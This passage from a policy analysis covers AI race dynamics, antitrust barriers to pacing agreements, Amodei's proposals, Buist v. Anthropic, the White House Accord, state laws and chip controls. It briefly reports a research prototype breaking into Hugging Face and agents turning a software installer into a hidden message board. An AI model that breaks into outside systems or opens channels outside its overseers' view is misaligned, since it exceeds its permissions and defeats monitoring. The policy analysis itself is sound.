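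Companies in a concentrated industry may also find it easier to steer their regulators, which economists call regulatory capture. AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model also influences when a competitor may sell one. A strict threshold could keep out rivals as well as dangerous models. This argument is about motive and doesn't show that any particular threshold is too strict. But a handful of companies can agree on what to ask of a government more easily than fifty can, and officials who depend on those companies for technical knowledge may struggle to refuse.

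The customer pressure that Askell and colleagues described works only if customers can switch to another developer. Gan's model leaves this pressure out. Competition probably helps most with faults that users notice, such as an assistant that deletes files or invents legal cases. It helps much less with a hidden flaw that could cause a catastrophe.

The case for having fewer developers is therefore strongest for rare accidents that could harm everyone, while the case for having more is strongest for everyday failures and the abuse of power. The models that support having fewer developers are more precise because they leave out most of the concerns of people who favor having more.

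### Mergers and hiring deals

Of the tools of competition law, merger control most directly affects the number of developers. Companies must notify authorities of large mergers in advance, and the authorities can block them. However, a company can absorb a rival without buying it. In an acqui-hire, it recruits the rival's founders and researchers and pays for a licence to its technology. No shares change hands, so the deal often escapes the notification rules.

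Microsoft made such a deal with the AI company Inflection, hiring almost all its staff, including its chief executive. *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated the arrangement as a merger and cleared it. The European Commission also looked at the deal but made no decision, for jurisdictional reasons. In January 2026, Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), confirmed that the agency was examining whether companies must report such deals. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would allow closer scrutiny of hiring deals that eliminate a young competitor.

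The European test is whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a merger reduces risk by weakening competition. Companies that defended a merger by saying it would let them slow down would therefore give competition authorities a reason to block it.

### The cloud companies' stakes

AI developers need vast amounts of computing power, and some of the companies that sell it also own stakes in the developers and compete with them. An FTC staff report (2025) examined such partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers. According to AI Central, Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and has rights to its technology until 2032 and a share of its revenue until 2030.

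Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 percent after the company's stock market debut in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the two stakes were worth more than $300 billion at the offer price. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no voting rights.

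But Anthropic depends on its investors in other ways. It has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, whether it uses them or not, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of its revenue came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

These stakes have mixed effects on the race. Google owns 13.7 percent of Anthropic, and those shares would lose value if Google took the lead from Anthropic. Google therefore gains only about 86 percent as much from winning a prize that would otherwise go to Anthropic, which should slightly weaken its incentive to hurry. The stake does not similarly weaken Anthropic's incentive to beat Google. The cloud companies' money also pays for more chips, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. The money probably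 also keeps independent developers in a race they could not otherwise afford.

An investment can also remove a competitor. In late 2024, the FTC sent Microsoft a long list of questions, about a third of them on AI. News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices* reports that one concern was whether Microsoft had dropped its own AI projects after investing in OpenAI. If so, the partnership left one fewer developer at the frontier. That would harm competition, but in Gan's model it would reduce the risk.

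### Bundling and dominance

The same FTC investigation covers bundling, which means selling several products as a package. Microsoft can put its AI assistant, Copilot, into the Office programs that customers already use, so a competitor has to persuade those customers to buy something extra. *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices* (Sophia) reports that in early 2026 the FTC demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's rivals about Microsoft's licensing terms and its bundling of AI and security software. *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* (Kim, 2026) reports that further details of the investigation emerged on 1 June.

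On 16 October 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which about 20 million people in the UK use every month. This status would let the CMA set rules for Microsoft's conduct. The CMA plans to examine whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms. The consultation on its *Proposed decision* (2026) has closed, and Macfarlanes expects a final decision by 13 February 2027 (*Windows Of Opportunity*, 2026).

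Microsoft rejects the CMA's view and says customers can use Copilot alongside competing services, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. Google and Apple already have the status for other products. The CMA has been gentler with cloud computing. An earlier inquiry recommended investigating Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services for the same status, but in March 2026 the CMA chose to seek voluntary changes from both companies, as Macfarlanes explains.

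Limits on bundling make it harder for a company to turn a lead in AI into control of the software market, which shrinks the prize for winning the race. They also help smaller AI companies survive, which increases the number of rivals if some of those companies build frontier models. Most companies that sell AI assistants do not train frontier models, so the effect on the prize may well be larger than the effect on the number of rivals. It is also uncertain which effect would be larger for requirements to open a platform to competitors' products.

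Competition authorities have paid little attention to these effects. Choi and colleagues list reports on AI models that the British, French, Japanese and Portuguese authorities published in 2023 and 2024, and observe that none systematically examined how competition affects safety. The authorities may consider safety somebody else's job. Another possible reason is international rivalry, which encourages each country to lower the barriers to entry for its own AI companies. In Gan's model, if this brought in more developers, the risk of catastrophe would rise unless the prize shrank enough to offset the increase.

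## Agreements among competitors to slow down

A merger can slow the race by removing a rival. Developers could also stay separate and sign a pacing agreement, in which they jointly slow the growth of capabilities until safety work catches up.

In Gan's model, an agreement to slow down removes the main disadvantage of caution. In the baseline, a developer that pauses alone for six months cuts its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 24 percent, but if all three developers pause, each keeps its 33 percent chance. The Future of Life Institute asked every developer for a six-month pause in 2023, and tens of thousands of people signed its open letter. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no company stopped, because none could be confident that the others would follow. A binding agreement might have given them that confidence, but it might have been illegal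 in the United States.

### Why a joint pause looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the **rule of reason**, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal **per se** (in themselves), whatever the companies' reasons for making them.

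AI companies that agree to develop and release fewer models are doing something similar to all the bakeries in a town agreeing to limit how much bread they bake. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such a pact, warns that a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classifies as a plain limit on output. The companies would face much less legal risk if they promised to fund safety research together while each set its own timetable, but that would not slow the race between them.

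A safety defence can fail even when a court considers the reasons for an agreement. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its case. AI developers who defend a pause by saying that competition makes them hurry are making much the same argument.

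Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't their customers. But a badly built bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the two cases differ mainly in scale.

The judges' suspicion has some basis. Gan's common rule on speed maximises the developers' joint profits, as a cartel tries to do, and customers have no say in it even though they must wait years longer for better models. Whether a lower risk of catastrophe makes up for the wait depends on how dangerous the technology is, and judges are poorly placed to estimate that.

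### Three ways to organise a pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a detailed scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance. Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each under section 1.

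| Version | What a developer commits to | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing: each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because section 1 requires an agreement |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor, which tests every company's models and triggers the pauses | Medium, because one company's failed test still stops another company's work |
| Formal agreement | A contract with its rivals to stop | High, because a court may find it illegal per se |

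The voluntary version carries the least legal risk but changes incentives the least, because a company that pauses still can't be sure its rivals will do the same. A pause is more likely to hold if the companies make firm commitments, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating. But a plaintiff would use those same features to prove that an agreement exists.

Signing separate contracts with an auditor, rather than an agreement with each other, gives developers only limited protection from antitrust law. In 2015 a US appeals court upheld a ruling that five publishers had conspired to raise e-book prices, although each had signed its own contract with Apple.

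OpenAI may already have promised something close to a pause. Its charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". As Felstead points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), a company may unilaterally stop competing, but assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent, and the two companies would then have an agreement. The charter doesn't define such a project precisely, so OpenAI may never do this.

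Legal uncertainty can also discourage companies from cooperating in ways that a court would allow. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared that including unreleased models would draw scrutiny from regulators. Another possible reason is that neither company wanted to show its next product to a competitor.

### A pause under European law

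Frontier developers also sell their models in Europe, so an American waiver would solve only part of the problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit or control "technical development". A pacing agreement fits this wording more closely than it fits the wording of the Sherman Act.

The European Commission has punished competitors for agreeing to hold back technical development. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The carmakers had agreed to do less for the public than they could have, whereas AI developers would be trying to reduce a public danger, but their agreement to slow down would also hold back technical development.

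However, European law allows companies to make the argument that failed for the engineers in America. Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in the market. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to society can also count if they reach the customers in the market concerned. Preventing a catastrophe would benefit nearly everyone, including people who pay for AI.

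The companies would have to prove all this themselves. They would need to explain how slowing technical development contributes to progress, and why a milder restriction would not be enough. If every leading developer joined, they might also struggle to show that enough competition remained. Joint safety research has a much better chance of being allowed, because the European Union favours research cooperation between companies with complementary skills.

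### Amodei's three steps

By June 2026, Anthropic had said that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He was worried by the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed less than two months earlier, and by the growing use of AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for research on alignment (getting models to act as people intend).

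Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators lasting access to its systems and training processes, much like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

A developer can take the first step alone, and Anthropic immediately committed to it. Antitrust law mainly affects the second step. Holland & Knight give the example of a rule that if a model can break into software at a certain success rate, it must pass particular alignment tests before its developer may continue. Developers could also agree to limit how much computing power they use for training or how much they let AI improve AI.

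Amodei recognised the legal problem. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the talks or at least made them possible by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Other chief executives responded within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes them as endorsing variations of the proposal, and *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (Outlook India) notes that neither Altman nor Musk accepted the whole plan.

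Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei compared the evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks. The evaluators would check whether a company follows the safety practices it has announced, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. They might have noticed the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in July.

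Evaluators could also make a joint pause easier to sustain. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms stop before the danger becomes too great if each can see immediately that the other has stopped. Developers could learn this sooner from an evaluator inside each company than from rumours or product launches. But an evaluator that worked for several developers would learn their release plans and would need strict rules about what it could pass on. If its reports triggered pauses at other companies, it would play the same role as the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, with the same legal risk.

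Critics doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei named METR as an evaluator, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face incident. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, calling METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* replies that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

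The same article reports that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from a developer may hesitate to report something that could end the contract. Federal bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't replace them with more agreeable ones. A public authority that chose the AI evaluators and paid them from a charge on all developers would avoid much of this problem.

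### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. They claim that the companies broke section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable.

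Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and write that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that the request for a waiver showed that the companies understood the legal risk, and that going ahead without one showed intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

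The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must contain facts that suggest one, because companies may act alike for their own reasons. A judge could read the September statements as four companies each announcing its own policy, like the voluntary pause in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is harder to explain this way, though that work may have concerned safety tests rather than speed.

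The plaintiffs seek an injunction and treble damages, or three times the loss. If a six-month slowdown made 20 million subscriptions at $20 a month worth 10 percent less, the loss would be $240 million and the damages $720 million. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford that, but it may not want to spend years in court, and state attorneys general could also sue. A company may also lose more in sales by holding back models than it would pay in damages.

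As of early December 2026, the press had not reported a ruling in the case. Even without one, the suit gives companies a reason to say less in public about slowing down. It would be unfortunate if they did, because outsiders can't judge a safety agreement they don't know about.

### The argument over a waiver

Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use both to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety. He said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting".

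Two former enforcers from the Biden administration also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to have Woodward's job, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit genuine safety work, so companies don't need an exemption for it.

An analysis of these statements on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' commentary, distinguishes sharing information from agreeing on the pace of development, which the public debate often mixes up. Sharing information about attacks and faulty models resembles cooperation that the agencies have accepted before, whereas agreeing on pace comes much closer to limiting output. Kanter is probably right about sharing information. But his answer doesn't help a developer that wants to pause only if its rivals do, and nobody has offered that developer much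 certainty.

Some smaller technology companies fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS. Townhall adds that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can afford and a start-up cannot. It also complains that Amodei's essay doesn't mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does. The objection that large companies would benefit is stronger against compulsory audits than against a pause. If only the most capable models have to wait, smaller companies gain time to catch up, at least until their own models reach the limit.

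*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggests ways to structure safety talks in the meantime. The scope of the request is also in dispute. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown.

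Felstead supports narrow protection for AI companies but opposes a general exemption, and wants conditions that would stop them from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) would not support a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

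### What each remedy would protect

| Remedy | Does it cover sharing safety information? | Does it cover an agreement to slow down? | Can customers still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance like the 2014 cybersecurity statement | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Business-review letter | Yes, if the department approves the plan | Only if the department approves the plan | Yes |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Often | No | Yes, but for actual damages only |
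| The same act with Felstead's amendment | Often | Yes, for specified dangers and a limited time | Yes, but for actual damages only |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Not over anything the exemption covers |
| Law that requires a pause | Only if the law says so | It replaces the agreement | Not over compliance with the law |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signatures of an attack, without raising antitrust concerns. Similar guidance for AI would let a developer warn its rivals that agents had turned a software installer into a message board. The 2014 statement did not cover sharing plans for output or prices, so it is a poor model for an agreement on speed. Courts may find such guidance persuasive, but it does not bind them or private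 plaintiffs.

The agencies could produce guidance fairly quickly, but they have been slow. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They took comments on a replacement from February to May 2026, but AI Central reported in August that they had issued nothing. One research group proposed that the new guidelines protect research cooperation when the participants' combined market share is below 25 percent. The leading AI developers together would almost certainly exceed that share.

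In a business-review letter, the Justice Department gives its view of a specific plan before companies carry it out. Such a letter suits a pause better than general guidance does, because the companies can describe exactly which test result would stop their work and what would let them resume. But they would have to reveal the details to the department, and customers could still sue.

Congress has already given research ventures some protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, which would reduce the damages in the subscription example from $720 million to $240 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open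 to review. Even then, a court applying the rule of reason might reject the safety argument, as happened in the engineers' case, so the amendment should state that preventing a catastrophe counts as a benefit.

A full exemption would be stronger. Felstead suggests extending a 2015 cybersecurity law, which protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats from antitrust claims, to cover the risks of frontier AI. Some senators had started on an AI exemption before Amodei published his essay. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, an effort associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. That exemption would help with pacing only if it covered agreements on speed as well as the exchange of information.

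Government mediation, which Amodei also suggested, gives companies little antitrust protection unless a law authorizes it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The ruling matters for voluntary arrangements such as the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 if companies use them to agree on how fast to develop AI.

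### A law that requires the pause

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop when a model reached a specified capability, the companies would not need an agreement with each other. They could campaign for the statute together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that joint lobbying does not violate the Sherman Act.

A statute also has economic advantages. Developers who negotiate a speed among themselves will consider their own profits, whereas Congress can also consider customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm. A statute can also bind companies that would never sign an agreement. Amodei gave this reason in his September essay for calling regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to pace AI.

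Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, focused on legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists several of his proposals. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its training or use if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The rules on internal use would have covered the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Zvi notes that Amodei presents these principles as a minimum and opposes a broad ban on state AI laws.

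*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were discussing a more modest measure in September. It would make developers show that they were taking reasonable precautions and let the government ask a federal court to block unsafe models. A duty to take precautions would not by itself slow all developers together, so a cautious company could still lose its lead. Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign such a law.

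## Why restraint must bind every developer

A cautious company can slow down without waiting for Congress, but its rivals can carry on, and in Gan's model most of the possible benefit is then lost.

### When one developer slows down

Gan supposes that one of three racing developers cuts its research from 50 to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the share a common rule would set for all three. The other two cut theirs only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint by one developer also achieves much less than the same restraint by all three.

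| Research share of the developer that slows | Research share of its rivals | Catastrophe probability if it slows alone | Catastrophe probability if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Most of the fall to 57 percent comes from the cautious developer's own work becoming safer. If its rivals had not reacted, the formulas would still give 61 percent.

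The cautious developer finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33 to about 1 percent. Although a catastrophe becomes less likely, the cautious developer's expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. Under the common rule, each of the three would have an expected payoff more than three times what it gets from racing.

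The developers might therefore all promise to keep to the common pace. Gan argues that a voluntary promise would not hold, and the formulas show how much a developer could gain by breaking it. If two developers kept their word and finished after 69 months, the third would do best by finishing in about 36 months. It would have an 86 percent chance of winning the prize and would expect to gain about 70 percent more than if it had kept its promise. The probability of catastrophe would rise from 6 percent to about 17 percent.

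### How rivals respond

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a believable promise to slow down makes rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up instead. When one developer drops back, each of the others becomes more likely to win. They are now in a closer contest with fewer serious competitors, so a month's head start changes their odds more, which encourages them to speed up. But they also expect to own more at the end, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down.

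For a small act of restraint, the fear of loss is stronger and rivals slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

where Π is the prize, B the stake and N the number of developers. If the prize is smaller than this, they speed up. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than three times the stake, and with four, more than eight times. A policy that shrinks the prize therefore slows the race as a whole, but makes it more likely that rivals will take advantage of one company's caution.

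Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize of exactly three times the stake, so rivals do not react to a very small slowdown. They do react when a competitor almost stops, because each of the remaining two then has nearly an even chance of winning, and hurrying by one month raises its expected winnings by 2.3 percent instead of 2.5 percent.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can change speed at any time, the result of slowing down first depends on whether the rival later joins in. A leader that slows down lets its rival catch up. It gives up its lead for a safer future if both then keep pace with safety research, but only loses ground if the rival keeps racing. In one of their examples, a leader that holds back until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns 1.5 percent less than if it had never slowed down. Even this small loss is enough to make a profit-maximising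 firm refuse to slow down.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Firms can match each other's restraint only if they can see it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between a firm building a model and releasing it. Rivals learn about the model only when it is released, so a longer delay lets a firm that secretly races build a larger lead.

The danger determines how much secrecy an understanding between firms can withstand. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profit at a rate of 100 percent a year, while its rival's development lowers that profit at a rate of 80 percent. Firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year, and safety research advances at half of the firms' top speed. The table gives the longest delay at which neither firm gains by secretly racing, for different levels of the hazard that begins once the leading model gets ahead of safety research.

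| Hazard (% a year) | Longest delay that still allows restraint |
|---|---|
| Below 10 | None: firms race even if they see everything |
| 12 | 3 months |
| 15 | 7 months |
| 20 | 14 months |
| 50 or more | Any delay |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern is general. Secrecy matters most when the danger is moderate. Restraint is never guaranteed, even where it is possible, because any delay also allows an equilibrium in which both firms race.

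The calculation probably understates the problem because it assumes that a hidden model endangers nobody until its release. OpenAI's research prototype broke into Hugging Face even though it was never released. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten or remove the delay, but this would work only if the rival learns what the evaluators see.

### The White House Accord

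On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

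The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the one-page text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
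3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The controls apply during training, so they would have covered the Hugging Face prototype. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, names no supervising agency and does not specify what the auditors must test.

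The signatories added dates on 3 December, but none requires an auditor to finish any work. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards must be in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said that by the same day the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

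*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation. Others think it adds little. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. It also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics that are driving unsafe decision-making".

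### Audits without a limit on speed

The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop AI. In Gan's model, it therefore leaves the racing hurdle unchanged, so any benefit has to come from more or better safety work.

Gan gives an upper estimate of that benefit by supposing that every developer raises its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. It would have fallen to about 46 percent if the developers had kept the same speed, but they raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, leaving none for customers. They speed up because another month of delay removes less hazard when models are safer, so waiting is worth less to them. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1 percent.

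Audits might instead make each hour of safety research more productive. A 25 percent increase would lower the probability to 63 percent if developers kept the same speed, and to 66 percent once they sped up.

A fall of 21 points would still be a large improvement, slightly more than one developer achieves by almost stopping. The first step in the case for the accord is weaker, because the accord does not require a company to spend five times as much on safety, or any particular amount.

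The model also leaves out what auditors mainly do, which is catch failures such as a monitoring system that somebody forgot to switch on or a warning that didn't reach the right team. Both contributed to the July break-in, and an auditor who caught such failures could reduce the risk without any new safety research. The model also doesn't allow for an auditor's findings persuading a board to postpone a release. That would slow one company, but its rivals might not follow. Audits could also reassure rivals that a company is not secretly racing, but the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

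The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Gan replies that this would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its speed.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have binding laws or soon will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that these developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

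Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The law thus makes one layer of the accord, independent audits, a legal duty.

None of these laws limits the speed of development. California's has some indirect effect, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If the company has promised to stop training at a certain level of danger, the state can fine it for continuing. But the company writes the framework itself and can include exceptions, as OpenAI did with its clause about less careful competitors. The fine, at most $1 million, is also very small compared with the value of a head start.

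### If other countries do not slow down

Congress could limit how fast every American developer advances, but Chinese developers would not be bound by that limit. Gan's common rule delays completion by more than four years, and the AI Futures Project estimates that China needs only about one year to catch up, so China would overtake the United States long before American developers finished.

Gan's model has no foreign developers, but its formulas can be used to roughly estimate the risk if one of the three developers is foreign and ignores the rule. If that developer fears a catastrophe as much as the others do, it does best by finishing in about three years, and the probability of catastrophe is about 17 percent. If it races at full speed, the probability is 39 percent. Both figures are well below the 75 percent when all three race.

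In this calculation, American restraint would therefore still make everyone safer, but the foreign developer would almost certainly win the prize. The calculation assumes that all three developers have equal computing power and that the two American ones hold back throughout. The objection is strongest when it concerns who will control the most powerful AI. A government that fears a Chinese lead more than an accident will not give up the lead for greater safety. Trump maintains that nobody can hold back AI development, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

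### Conditions on market access

A country could apply the rule to every model sold there, wherever its developer trained it. The European Union's AI Act already covers foreign companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Act does not limit the speed of AI development, but a law that did could use the same method.

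Losing a large market could outweigh a considerable head start. In Gan's baseline, a year's head start raises a developer's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. Even without counting the extra danger, hurrying to gain that lead would no longer be worthwhile if the developer lost just over a quarter of its sales and future value as punishment.

This works on companies that want foreign customers, but it has much less effect on a developer with a huge home market or one that builds AI for an army. A company can also publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and border officials cannot stop a download the way they can stop a car. Enforcement is difficult too, because regulators cannot tell from a finished model how quickly its developer built it. They would need access to training records abroad, and the foreign government might refuse or retaliate against American companies.

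### Limits on rivals' computing power

The United States can also try to slow its rivals by restricting their access to chips. Chinese companies got around earlier export controls by renting advanced chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

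The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Gan's formulas suggest that partial restrictions achieve less. A developer with half the usual computing power takes 22 months to finish instead of 18, because its supply keeps growing and halving its computing power less than doubles the time it needs for the same research. To delay it by a year, the restrictions would have to remove about 85 percent of its computing power.

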